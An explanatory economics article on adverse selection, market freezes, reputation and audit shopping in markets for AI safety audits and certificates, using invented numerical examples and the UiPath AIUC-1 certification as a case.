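# Adverse selection and market freezes in markets for AI safety audits and certifications

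## What AI audits and certificates are, and what their buyers cannot see

An AI safety audit is an outside assessment of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a report or an opinion. A certificate is a public statement that the system or company met a standard. It may follow an audit, and it usually reports only a pass. Customers cannot take an AI system apart and check it, so firms that build or deploy AI buy audits, much as makers of electrical goods pay testing laboratories. But customers usually cannot check the audit either. Economists have studied this problem since George Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars, in which sellers of good cars leave the market because buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see. Few researchers have modelled or measured the market for AI audits itself, so most conclusions about it come from theory and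 from older industries.

### Two sales and one certificate

A certificate connects two markets. In the audit market, a developer or deployer of AI is the client, which picks an auditor, settles the scope and pays the fee. In the market for certified systems, the same company is the seller, and a customer pays it for a system that comes with a certificate. That customer is a relying buyer, someone who acts on a certificate they didn't commission. Insurers, investors and government agencies can also be relying buyers, even if they never use the system. A client may learn something useful from an audit, but much of the audit's value to the client depends on other people accepting the certificate. When customers doubt certificates, auditors soon can't charge as much.

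UiPath, a listed company that sells office automation software, went through both sales in 2026. Some of its products are AI agents, programs that receive a goal and choose and carry out the steps with little supervision. UiPath wanted a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for such agents that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. UiPath had already joined the standard's founding technical contributors and named Schellman, an IT and cybersecurity audit firm, as its auditor. Schellman's *How UiPath Is Building Trust in Agentic AI with AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) gives the firms' long-standing relationship as one reason for the choice.

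The work usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). It starts with choosing which agents to assess. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and help to close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agents with test scenarios that try, for instance, to make them leak data or misuse their tools. UiPath (2026) put the number of scenarios at more than 2,000 in its announcement of 9 March. Schellman examines the evidence and judges whether the client conforms to the standard, but AIUC issues the certificate. Neither UiPath nor Schellman stated the fee.

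UiPath then took the certificate into the other market, where its chief information security officer presented it to customers as independent validation that the agents protect their data and stay within approved boundaries. A bank that bought an agent because of this certificate would not have chosen the auditor or the scope, or watched the tests. It would not know how many weaknesses AIUC's staff found and fixed beforehand, or how closely Schellman read the evidence. It could learn some of this by asking. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly retest. The bank would still have to guess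 how careful the auditor was. BSI also offers the controls audit for AIUC-1, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation for it, so two identical certificates can rest on the work of different firms.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, insurance

People in the field use these four words loosely. UiPath's 2,000 scenarios were only an evaluation, the first of the four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it. Typically an evaluator, who can be the system's own developer, gives the system questions or scenarios and studies the responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make the results informative outside the settings of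 the test.

An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. For frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, they also require the auditor to be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They leave aside companies that only deploy other people's systems, but say that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying frontier model.

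*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes certification as formal recognition that a company meets a benchmark, often following an audit. Certificates differ in what they recognise. UiPath also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. That certificate does not endorse any particular system, model or vendor, according to *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, from the audit firm Linford & Co. It is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. An AIUC-1 certificate covers the behaviour of particular agents and lasts twelve months. A customer who sees both badges on a vendor's website could easily mistake them for two assessments of the same thing.

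Insurance pays after harm has happened. An insurer does not publicly promise that a system is safe, but unlike most auditors, it loses money directly when it misjudges the risk. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, put them through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, earned the AIUC-1 certificate and then obtained a policy that covers the agents' actions. The insurer in such a deal is a buyer that relies on the testing and has an unusually strong reason to care about its quality.

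### How deep an audit goes

Two genuine audits can differ greatly in what they are able to find. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that outsiders can tell how far to trust an audit's conclusion. They give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor works from | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
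| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to the system from outside; the company's own statements, taken largely at face value | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need skilled probing; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
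| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any area | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

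As of January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and the two highest levels as not yet feasible. So the audits customers could rely on then were good at catching mistakes but poor at catching deliberate deception by the client.

The levels would help a buyer who relies on the audit, because the report would state how deep the audit went. They would show less about how audits at the same level differ. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 describes a three-week evaluation in which "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A team that found nothing could honestly write that whether it had spent all three weeks attacking the system or had only run a public test set on the first afternoon.

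Brundage and colleagues want credible audits partly for an economic reason. They argue that responsible developers bear higher internal safety costs, while less cautious rivals can make similar claims more cheaply. Without audits to expose the difference, the market is prone to adverse selection, in which quality falls because sellers can judge it and buyers cannot. They make this argument in a couple of sentences and give no data on what developers spend on safety, whether customers pay more for it, or whether careful developers have lost business. Several of them also work for organisations that carry out assessments, including two at AIUC, and have an interest in more demand for audits. Still, the reasoning is standard economics, and it also applies to auditors, because a rigorous auditor bears costs that a lax one avoids and both can issue the same pass.

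### Why a quiet year proves so little

Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before purchase, as they can check a shirt's colour or an auditor's fee. They can judge an experience good only by using it. After using an AI agent for a month, for example, a firm knows whether it sorts invoices quickly. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is a familiar example, because even a satisfied owner does not know whether the old part needed replacing.

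Safety against rare failures is close to a credence good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the systems that a rigorous auditor passes each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and the systems that a lax auditor passes each have a 5% chance. A customer runs one certified system for three years, initially thinking the auditor is equally likely to be rigorous or lax. The chance of no serious failure in that time is 0.99³, about 97%, if the auditor is rigorous, and 0.95³, about 86%, if it is lax. After three years without a serious failure, the customer should put the probability that the auditor is rigorous at 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.86), or about 53%, only three points higher than at the start. A serious failure in the first year would have raised the probability that the auditor is lax from 50% to about 83%.

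A single buyer can barely tell the auditors apart. Someone who could follow 100 systems from each auditor for a year would expect one failure among one auditor's systems and five among the other's, which would usually be enough to distinguish them. But somebody has to collect the failures and sort them by auditor, and some failures may never be discovered. For example, customers may never notice that an agent has leaked their data.

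The client sees more of the audit than the relying buyer does, because it watches the auditor at work and knows which questions the auditor didn't ask. It may recognise a lax audit and not mind. Zeltser sees a precedent in SOC 2, an older attestation of service companies' security controls, where auditors' promises of "fast and easy" have threatened the attestation's credibility. This is one practitioner's judgement about a neighbouring industry, not a finding about AI audits.

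### Which failure is it?

Adverse selection concerns who is in the market, while moral hazard is a cut in effort after the parties have signed, which is possible because nobody can observe the effort. For example, an audit firm that has never employed anyone able to draw out a model's hidden capabilities could undercut its rivals because it saves those salaries. If skilled rivals leave and firms like this one remain, that is adverse selection, and an entry examination for auditors would help. In a case of moral hazard, a firm with excellent staff might win a fixed-fee contract and then hand the job to trainees with a checklist. This firm would pass the examination, so to change its behaviour somebody must inspect its working papers or make it pay for the faults it misses.

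Developers can also become less careful after signing. A vendor might loosen a safety filter once it has its certificate, to please users or save money. Brundage and colleagues treat such changes, innocent or otherwise, as configuration drift, a reason an audit can become outdated. A one-off audit, however rigorous, would not protect against them. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring technical testing at least every three months for a certificate to stay valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified vendor's guide.

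Hidden quality can also damage a market in two ways, and an ordinary slump can resemble either. Suppose ten firms audit AI agents for hospitals, three of them rigorously. Hospitals cannot tell which three, so vendors will not pay the higher fee for a rigorous audit. The three close and the other seven take over their clients, an outcome called crowding out. The number of certificates may not fall, so anyone who judged the market by its sales would think it healthy.

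In a market freeze, trade stops even though both sides could still gain from it. Hospitals stop believing any certificate and vendors stop buying audits, although a hospital would gladly cover the cost of a rigorous audit if it could be sure of getting one. An ordinary fall in demand would look the same in the sales figures. For example, if hospital budgets shrink, hospitals buy fewer agents and vendors need fewer audits, even though everyone knows which auditors are good. Publishing the auditors' records might revive a frozen market, but it would not help if hospitals were only short of money.

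When insurers refuse to cover AI harms, the cause could be a market freeze from adverse selection, or it could be that neither insurers nor developers can estimate the risks. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and they argue that without verified data adverse selection prevents meaningful cover. They compare early cyber insurance, which struggled until standardised security assessments supplied the data. They also describe AI risks as novel and poorly characterised, which suggests that developers may not know them either. In that case insurers would need better tests rather than more candour, because developers cannot disclose what they have not found out. The paper has no data to show which problem keeps insurers away.

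## How hidden quality drives careful auditors out of the market

Adverse selection among auditors is easiest to follow when a company wants an audit for its own use. Suppose a bank has built an AI agent to handle loan applications and hires an outside auditor to look for faults before launch. Only the bank will read the report, so it wants a good one. (The incentives change when the client pays and others rely on the result.) But only the auditor knows how thorough the audit will be. The bank is in the same position as the used-car buyer in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), whose title uses American slang for bad cars. Akerlof called the car market a "finger exercise", chosen because it is easy to picture. The audit example below is also an exercise, and its numbers are invented.

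### Paying for the average

A rigorous audit is worth 100 to the bank, because it finds faults that would be expensive later, and it costs the auditor 70. A lax audit is worth 20 and costs 10. Both are worth doing, since the rigorous audit creates a gain of 30 and the lax one a gain of 10. The fee only determines how the bank and the auditor split the gain. If banks could tell the two kinds of audit apart, both would sell, each at its own price.

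Since banks can't tell, they have to think in averages. Say that a share q of auditors is rigorous. A bank that picks one at random can expect an audit worth

100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q

and it won't pay more than that. A rigorous auditor won't work for less than 70. So rigorous auditors stay only if 20 + 80q is at least 70, which means that q must be at least 0.625, or five auditors in eight.

At q = 0.75, banks will pay up to 80 and all auditors stay in business. The average gain from an audit is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25. Now suppose banks come to believe that only half of auditors are rigorous, although the true share is still 0.75. They will pay at most 60, so rigorous auditors leave because they would lose at least 10 on every job. Banks then infer that any auditor still offering audits is lax, and they will pay no more than 20. The lax auditors, whose costs are 10, stay. They make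 up a quarter of the original auditors and each creates a gain of 10, so the average gain across all the original auditors falls by 90%, to 2.5.

This is crowding out, and it can be hard to notice because banks end up paying no more than 20 for audits worth 20 and have nothing to complain about. The whole loss is the rigorous audits that no longer take place. Akerlof considered this the major cost of dishonesty in trade, larger than what cheated buyers lose. He compared it to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, but noted that people spending coins can usually tell the good from the bad, while in his market only the seller can.

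The same arithmetic explains why a lax auditor has so little reason to improve. Suppose 75 of 100 auditors are rigorous, and one of the lax ones becomes rigorous too. It spends 60 more on each audit, which makes the audit worth 80 more. But banks can't see which auditor improved. They see at most that the average audit is now worth 80.8 instead of 80, so the auditor and its 99 competitors can each charge 0.8 more.

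### From crowding out to a freeze

Trade stops altogether in this example only if a lax audit is worth less than it costs. Suppose it is worth only 5, because the report is boilerplate and the bank's staff lost a week answering questions for it. Rigorous auditors now stay only if banks believe that their share of the market is at least about 0.68. If banks believe the share is 0.5, they will pay at most 52.5, so the rigorous auditors leave. Nobody buys the remaining lax audits, because they cost 10 and are worth 5. An audit might even have negative value if it gave the bank false confidence.

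When quality comes in many grades, a market can freeze even though every audit is worth more than it costs. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An auditor of quality x has a cost of x, and its audit is worth 1.5x to the client. If clients could observe quality, every audit would go ahead. But at any price p up to 1, only auditors with a quality of p or less will offer their services, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average audit is then worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to clients, which is less than the price. Above a price of 1, every auditor takes part, but the average audit is still worth only 0.75, so clients won't buy at any positive price.

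The market collapses in steps. If clients expect every auditor to take part, they will pay up to 0.75. Auditors above 0.75 then leave, which lowers the value of the average audit to about 0.56. Auditors above 0.56 leave next, and the value falls to 0.42, then 0.32, and so on towards zero. Akerlof's version has qualities from 0 to 2 and otherwise works the same way.

Whether the market collapses completely depends on how much clients value audits and how bad the worst auditor is. If clients valued audits at twice their cost, a price of 1 would keep every auditor in the market. A price of 1 would also keep every auditor if the lowest quality were one third instead of zero, because the average audit would then be worth exactly 1 to clients. A market can also collapse partially. In the textbook chapter *Adverse Selection* (Rasmusen, 2005), cars are spread evenly in quality from 2,000 to 6,000,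 and buyers value them 20% more than sellers do. The price settles at 3,000, and only the worst quarter of the cars are sold. Nobody can tell which case applies to AI audits without estimates of what good and bad ones are worth to clients.

The collapse also requires auditors to know how good they are. Akerlof points out that if buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, even a vague one, trade goes ahead as it would with full information. This may describe parts of AI auditing. A team can work hard and honestly without knowing whether its tests would catch a capability that a model is hiding, and then it has no special reason to leave when clients pay a price based on average quality. Levin (2001) finds in *Information and the Market for Lemons* that giving sellers better information can raise the amount of trade, but can also lower it by making buyers warier of whatever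 is still for sale. Peer review that told auditors how good they were but kept the results from clients could therefore make adverse selection worse.

Akerlof illustrated his model with examples, none of which is a strict test of it. The best known is medical insurance for older Americans before the government provided it. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. His explanation is that charging more wouldn't have helped insurers, because a higher premium drives away the healthiest customers first. This is plausible, but lower incomes after retirement could explain part of the gap.

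### Two outcomes with the same auditors

The earlier market, in which three-quarters of auditors are rigorous, can have two outcomes even when every bank knows that share. If banks expect all auditors to offer their services, they pay up to 80, and all auditors do so. If banks expect only lax auditors to offer their services, they pay 20, and only lax auditors do. Either way, the banks' expectation proves correct. Economists call both outcomes equilibria, because nobody has a reason to act differently at the going price.

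The bad outcome is fragile if clients set the fees. Crawford (2009), in *Lecture Notes for Economics 200Cb*, makes this argument about firms that hire workers of unknown ability. When wages are stuck at a low level, one firm can offer more, attract better workers and make a profit, and the others must follow. Similarly, one bank could offer 75 for an audit while the others offer less. Both kinds of auditors would apply, three-quarters of them rigorous, and the bank would get an audit worth 80 on average.

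But this only works if the bank is right about what share of auditors are rigorous. A bank that believes half of them are expects an audit worth 60 for a fee of 75, so it doesn't offer that fee. It could discover its mistake by hiring auditors at the higher fee and seeing how they did, but it has already decided not to. Mistaken pessimism is therefore harder to escape than a failure to coordinate.

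Economists disagree about how often a market has more than one equilibrium. *Equilibrium and Adverse Selection* (Rose, 1993) showed that there is only one if quality follows certain standard distributions. The example has two because its auditors fall into two groups with a wide gap in quality between them. Real audit firms might also fall into separate groups, for instance if some employ people who can attack a model and others only read documents, or their quality might vary smoothly.

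### Fees that differ, and effort that changes

In Akerlof's model, every car sells at the same price. Audit fees vary widely, and much of the variation reflects differences a client can see, such as whether the auditor tests from outside for three weeks or has access to internal documents for a year. Assuming a single price is therefore reasonable only for audits that look alike on paper, such as those offered in several bids for the same three-week test.

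Even then, the outcome depends on who proposes the fee. *The Nature of Equilibrium in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Wilson, 1980) compares markets in which an auctioneer, the buyers or the sellers set the price. Only an auctioneer always produces a single price at which supply equals demand. When buyers or sellers set the price, several prices can coexist, with too many sellers at some of them. Rasmusen illustrates this with an eccentric car buyer who values only high quality, and a hospital could be in the same position. Suppose half of auditors are rigorous and ordinary clients pay 20. A rigorous audit is worth 300 to the hospital, and a lax one is worth nothing. The hospital offers 70, auditors of both kinds apply, and the expected value of the audit is 150. Every lax auditor prefers the hospital's contract to an ordinary one, so there are far more applicants than jobs. By paying more,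 the hospital has raised its chance of a rigorous audit from zero to one half, but it still can't tell which kind it got.

A rigorous auditor could try to show its quality by charging more, but a lax auditor can charge a high fee too. If the lax auditor charges 75 and clients believe it is rigorous, it earns 65 per client, compared with 10 when it charges 20. It therefore gains by pretending unless the higher fee drives away about 85% of its clients. A rigorous auditor would rather have a few clients at 75 than none. *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) explains that high prices can signal quality because lost sales hurt the low-cost seller most, and that the price can be less distorted once more buyers are informed. In this example, most clients would have to go without a rigorous audit to make the signal believable.

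A car's quality is also fixed when it comes up for sale, whereas an auditor can decide how hard to work on each job. A rigorous auditor that can get only 60 can stay open by doing the kind of audit that costs 10 and keeping the difference, at least until clients notice. This is moral hazard, and for clients the result is much the same as crowding out. It may be easier to reverse, though, because a firm that has kept its skilled staff can return to rigorous work as soon as fees recover, while a firm that has closed would have to hire and train people again.

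### Clients who can judge an audit

Some clients know more than the bank in the example. A company that runs its own tests on AI models can see what is missing from an auditor's report. Suppose 100 clients each want one audit a year, and 100 auditors, half of them rigorous, can each do one. Suppose also that 20 of the clients can recognise a rigorous auditor. Without those 20, all the rigorous auditors would leave. With them, 20 rigorous auditors find work at a fee somewhere between 70 and 100, and the other 30 leave. So a minority of informed clients can keep some rigorous auditors in business, but that doesn't help the other 80 clients. They can hire only the 50 lax auditors, so 50 get a lax audit and 30 get none.

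Informed clients can even leave other clients worse off. Suppose that in the market with 75 rigorous auditors, where everyone traded at prices up to 80, 40 clients learn to recognise the rigorous ones. These clients choose first and hire 40 of them. The other 60 clients are left with 35 rigorous auditors and 25 lax ones, so the rigorous share falls to 58% and an average audit is worth about 67. At that price the remaining 35 rigorous auditors can't cover their costs, so they leave, and the number of rigorous audits falls from 75 to 40.

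The harm arises because only a few clients have this knowledge. If all 100 clients could recognise a rigorous auditor, all 75 would have work. This fits Levin's finding that making sellers' private information public always improves trade, as long as buyers buy less when prices rise. The example also assumes that an auditor can't take on a second client. If the informed clients' auditors could take on more clients, and other clients could see who had hired them, those clients could hire the same auditors.

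### The price of a good name

Akerlof's buyers come to the market once, but many audits are repeat business, and a client that can go elsewhere next year has some power over its auditor. Akerlof mentions brand names as a remedy, since a disappointed customer can retaliate by not buying the brand again. That threat works only if the auditor earns more than its costs, because otherwise it loses no future profit by cheating once and closing.

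Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that high quality must therefore sell for more than it costs, and how much more can be worked out for the example. Suppose an auditor charges p for a yearly audit and the client finds out within the year whether the work was lax. If the auditor stays rigorous, it earns p − 70 every year. If it cheats, it earns p − 10 once and nobody hires it again. At an interest rate of r, a yearly income that starts today is worth (1 + r)/r times the yearly amount. Staying rigorous is at least as profitable if

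(1 + r)/r × (p − 70) ≥ p − 10

which simplifies to p ≥ 70 + 60r. At 10% interest the fee must be at least 76. The 6 above cost is the premium, and it depends on how much the auditor could save by cheating. Shapiro derived the general rule in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the working paper behind the article. The price equals the cost of the good, plus r times the difference between that cost and the cost of the lowest quality on sale.

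The premium rises above 6 if cheating takes longer to hurt the auditor, because r in this formula is the interest over that whole time. If clients buy an audit only every three years, the fee must be about 90. If clients take five years to discover lax work, the fee must be about 107. That is more than the 100 the audit is worth, so reputation can no longer support rigorous audits. Shapiro also considers quality that buyers may never discover, such as safety features. If the client has only some chance of discovering lax work in a given year, the premium of 6 must be divided by that chance. With these numbers, the fee stays within 100 only if the chance is at least one in five.

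Safety audits may well fall short of that. If a serious failure were the only sign of a lax audit, and each system that a lax auditor had passed had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the fee would have to be 190. One client's experience is not enough to keep an auditor careful. If an auditor had 20 such clients who heard about each other's failures, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 64%, and a fee of about 79 would be enough. This assumes that clients take any failure as proof of lax work, which is unfair to rigorous auditors. With 20 clients and a failure rate of 1%, a rigorous auditor would also see at least one failure in about 18% of years, and would need a higher fee to make up for clients lost through bad luck.

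Other models of reputation reach similarly qualified conclusions. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) shows that sellers who set their quality once and for all set it lower than they would if buyers could see it, because the reward for quality arrives late. The model in *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson 1983) is closer to audits, because customers can judge quality only imperfectly even after use. Good firms still end up with more customers, since fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in new ones. But the outcome depends a good deal on what customers tell each other, and an audit client may not want to tell anyone what its auditor missed.

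A new auditor also has to pay to build its reputation. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer must sell at the price of the lowest quality until it has proved itself. A rigorous newcomer would get 10 for its first audit, lose 60 on it, and then earn back 6 a year, which just covers the loss at 10% interest. Shapiro concludes that reputation need not keep new firms out or give established ones power over prices. Akerlof was less optimistic and expected the institutions that vouch for quality to lead to concentrations of power.

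Firms in a young industry have no established reputation unless they bring one from another field. Akerlof noted that companies often launch new products under old brand names for this reason. Schellman and BSI entered AI agent auditing with reputations they had built in other kinds of auditing and certification. Clients can reasonably infer that such firms have a lot to lose from a scandal, but they learn less about whether the firms' staff know how to judge an AI agent.

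## When the client pays for the audit and others rely on it

The bank in the last section wanted a thorough audit because it would read the results itself, but a developer that needs a certificate to show customers mostly wants to pass. No used-car buyer prefers a bad car to a good one at the same price, but this developer may prefer a lax audit even if a rigorous one is free, because the rigorous auditor might fail its system. A rigorous auditor can therefore charge more only if customers pay more for the systems it has passed, which depends on what they infer from the certificate.

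### A certificate without the auditor's name

Suppose 60% of AI systems are safe and worth 100 each to a customer, and the other 40% are unsafe and worth nothing. Developers know whether their systems are safe. Customers buy only certified systems, and the certificate doesn't show which auditor issued it. A rigorous auditor charges 30 and passes all safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A lax auditor charges 2 and passes everything.

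If all developers use the lax auditor, 60 in 100 certified systems are safe and customers pay 60. A safe developer then keeps 58. It would keep only 30 if it switched to the rigorous auditor, because customers couldn't tell the two certificates apart and would still pay 60. So even safe developers choose the lax auditor, and the rigorous auditor has no clients.

The result would be the same if customers were more trusting. Suppose they believe that every developer uses the rigorous auditor. That auditor would pass 68 of every 100 systems, and 60 of those 68 would be safe, so a certified system would be worth about 88. The table shows how much a developer can expect to keep after paying its auditor.

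| Developer and auditor | Certified system sells for 60 | Certified system sells for 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, lax auditor | 58 | 86 |
| Safe, rigorous auditor | 30 | 58 |
| Unsafe, lax auditor | 58 | 86 |
| Unsafe, rigorous auditor | −18 | −12 |

A safe developer saves 28 by using the lax auditor, whatever customers pay. A higher price raises the value of all certificates equally, so it doesn't bring rigorous auditors back, as it could in the bank's market. The share of auditors who are rigorous hardly matters either, because one lax auditor with enough staff could take every client.

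A developer that doesn't know whether its system is safe has even more reason to avoid scrutiny. It has a 68% chance of passing the rigorous audit, so at a price of 60 it can expect to keep about 11, compared with 58 if it avoids that audit. It would choose the rigorous audit only if learning about its own system were worth at least 47.

Developers in this market can't sell without a certificate, so they pay for one even though it gives customers no information. Alessandro Lizzeri found a similar result in a 1999 model, which Stahl and Strausz (2017) discuss in *Certification and Market Transparency*. In that model, a certifier with no competitors makes the most money from certificates that reveal no information, and customers assume that anything without a certificate is of the worst quality. In the example, a lax auditor without competitors could charge close to 60.

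How much society loses depends on the damage unsafe systems do to people outside the sale. Without such damage, it loses nothing, because customers pay 60 for systems worth 60 on average, and rigorous audits would only add 28 per system to costs. But suppose each unsafe system in use does 100 of damage to outsiders, such as patients or loan applicants. Rigorous audits of 100 systems would keep out 32 unsafe ones and prevent 3,200 of damage for 2,800 in extra fees. The audits would be worth doing, but the people they would protect don't choose the auditor.

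The result can change once customers know which auditor is which and how carefully each one works. UiPath's customers at least have the name.

### Shopping for a pass

Even if the lax auditors have gone and only honest, careful ones remain, certificates become less reliable when developers can try several auditors and hide failed audits. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing with any one auditor. If the auditors' errors are independent, its chance of at least one pass is 36% with two auditors and 49% with three. If every developer of an unsafe system tries three auditors, only about 75 in 100 certified systems are safe, compared with 88 if each could try only once.

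This is audit shopping, in which the client looks for an auditor who will pass its system and leaves unfavourable opinions unpublished. Economists have studied it mostly in credit ratings, where a company that sells bonds or similar assets pays an agency to rate how likely they are to default. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller who sees honest ratings from several agencies and discloses only the best before auctioning the asset. Ratings of a simple asset are much alike, so the seller gains little from collecting several, but it has a reason to shop when the asset is complex enough for the ratings to differ.

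In the audit example, this is the difference between independent and shared errors. If all three auditors ran the same public tests, they would all pass an unsafe system or all fail it. The client would gain nothing by shopping among them, but the audits would be no better at finding faults. When auditors use more varied methods, they find more faults between them, but the client also has more chances to find an auditor who missed the problem.

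Whether an unsafe developer gains from shopping for an auditor also depends on when it pays the fee. If it must pay 30 before each attempt, it won't try even once, because a 20% chance of a sale that brings in at most 100 is worth at most 20. If it pays only for a certificate it chooses to publish, a failed attempt costs nothing, so it may as well try every auditor.

Credit rating agencies have typically worked on the second basis. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) combines it with two other conflicts, the agencies' wish to attract business by understating risk and the willingness of some investors to believe whatever rating they see. The 2010 working paper of the same title sets out the model. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. The agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal of quality and proposes a rating,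 and the seller of the investment decides whether to pay for publication. If an investment defaults after a good rating, the agency's reputation suffers by an amount the model takes as given.

A rating agency in this position inflates a rating when the fee outweighs the expected loss of reputation. Suppose an auditor discovers that a system is unsafe and will earn 30 if it passes the system. If the system has a one in four chance of failing publicly, the auditor needs a reputation worth more than 120 to lose in order to stay honest. If the chance is one in twenty, it needs one worth more than 600. Bolton and colleagues conclude that rating inflation is worse in booms, when defaults are less likely and more investors are trusting. They also find that agencies are more lenient with larger and repeat clients.

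They also find, more surprisingly, that two agencies are often worse than one. A second opinion helps investors who think about which opinions are missing. Take 100 systems from the example, and suppose that every developer tries two rigorous auditors and pays only for passes. All 60 safe systems pass twice. Of the 40 unsafe ones, between one and two pass twice and about 13 pass once. A customer who understands this rejects any system with a single certificate, and about 97% of the systems with two are safe. A trusting customer pays 88 for a system with one certificate, even though it is certainly unsafe. Adding the second auditor raises the number of unsafe systems with at least one certificate from 8 to about 14.

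Bolton and colleagues find that a single rating agency is more efficient than two under a broad range of assumptions. When they extend the model to two periods, so that a damaged reputation hurts an agency through lost future business, a single agency is more efficient in every case. This result depends on the model's trusting investors, because without them hiding a bad rating would mislead nobody.

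### Do AI developers shop?

Some of these assumptions fit AI well. The client chooses and pays the auditor, and usually has no duty to tell customers about an earlier audit that went badly. AI systems are also complex enough for competent auditors to disagree, because the result may depend on who tests the system.

Trusting customers are plausible too. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers may take ratings at face value because their pay depends little on how their investments perform, or because rules require them to buy only highly rated assets. A procurement officer who needs a certificate on file before signing a contract is in a similar position, because the certificate meets the requirement whether or not the audit was rigorous.

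It is less clear that clients pay AI auditors only for a favorable result, since firms such as UiPath and Schellman don't disclose the fee. If auditors charge for their time regardless of what they find, they have less to gain from passing a bad system, although they may still hope for the client's business next year. High fees in advance would also discourage clients from shopping around for an auditor, as in the example above.

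An investor who learns that a bond failed with one agency and passed with another should suspect shopping. But an AI developer can also repair its system between audits, so a customer who learns the same about an AI agent would need to know whether the developer had changed anything in between. AIUC helps its clients prepare for the audit, much as rating agencies sold pre-rating assessments. Such help can make a system safer, but it can also teach the client how to pass, and customers can't tell the difference from the certificate.

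Only a few firms audit against AIUC-1, so a client that fails one audit soon runs out of other auditors to try under that standard. But it could choose a different standard or leave its weakest agents out of the audit, and a customer who counted only the auditors would miss this kind of shopping.

The model probably overstates how much concern for reputation would restrain auditors of AI. Investors can see a default and connect it to a rating, but an AI agent's failures may stay hidden, so the auditor has less reason to resist a client who wants a pass. No study in this literature measures how often AI developers discard an unfavourable audit, and a discarded audit leaves little evidence.

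### If customers bought the audit

Stahl and Strausz find that certification works better when the seller buys it than when the customer does. Their comparison assumes that certifiers always report truthfully, so it leaves out lax auditing, the problem that having the customer pay is meant to solve.

An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. A developer sells one system to one customer. There is a 40% chance that the system is good, in which case it is worth 100 to the customer and costs 55 to build. Otherwise it is bad, and it is worth 20 and costs nothing to build. Only the developer knows which it is. The average value is 52, so a price based on the average wouldn't cover the cost of building a good system. A certifier can determine which kind it is, at a cost of 5.

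Suppose first that the developer buys the certificate. The certifier has no competitors and charges 45, the most a good developer can afford. Good developers pay it and sell their systems for 100. Bad developers don't buy a certificate, so customers infer that any system without one is bad and pay 20 for it. Customers therefore know the quality of every system, certified or not, and every system sells.

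Now suppose that the customer buys the certificate. A good developer asks 60. A bad developer can ask 20, or it can ask 60 and hope that the customer doesn't test. In equilibrium it asks 60 two-thirds of the time. A customer who sees a price of 60 therefore faces even odds of a good or a bad system. The customer pays for a test two-thirds of the time and otherwise buys without one. The customer can't always test, because then no bad developer would ask 60 and there would be no reason to test.

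The certifier's choice of fee makes this worse. A customer who is nearly certain of the quality won't pay much for a test, so the certifier does best by keeping customers unsure. In the example it charges 20, which produces the even odds. The paper's formulas give a total gain from trade, after certification costs, of 22 per system if customers buy the certificate and 28 if developers do. Most of the difference comes from bad systems that are worth 20 to the customer but go unsold because the developer asks 60 and the customer checks. The certifier also prefers to sell to developers, since it earns an average of 16 per system instead of 8.

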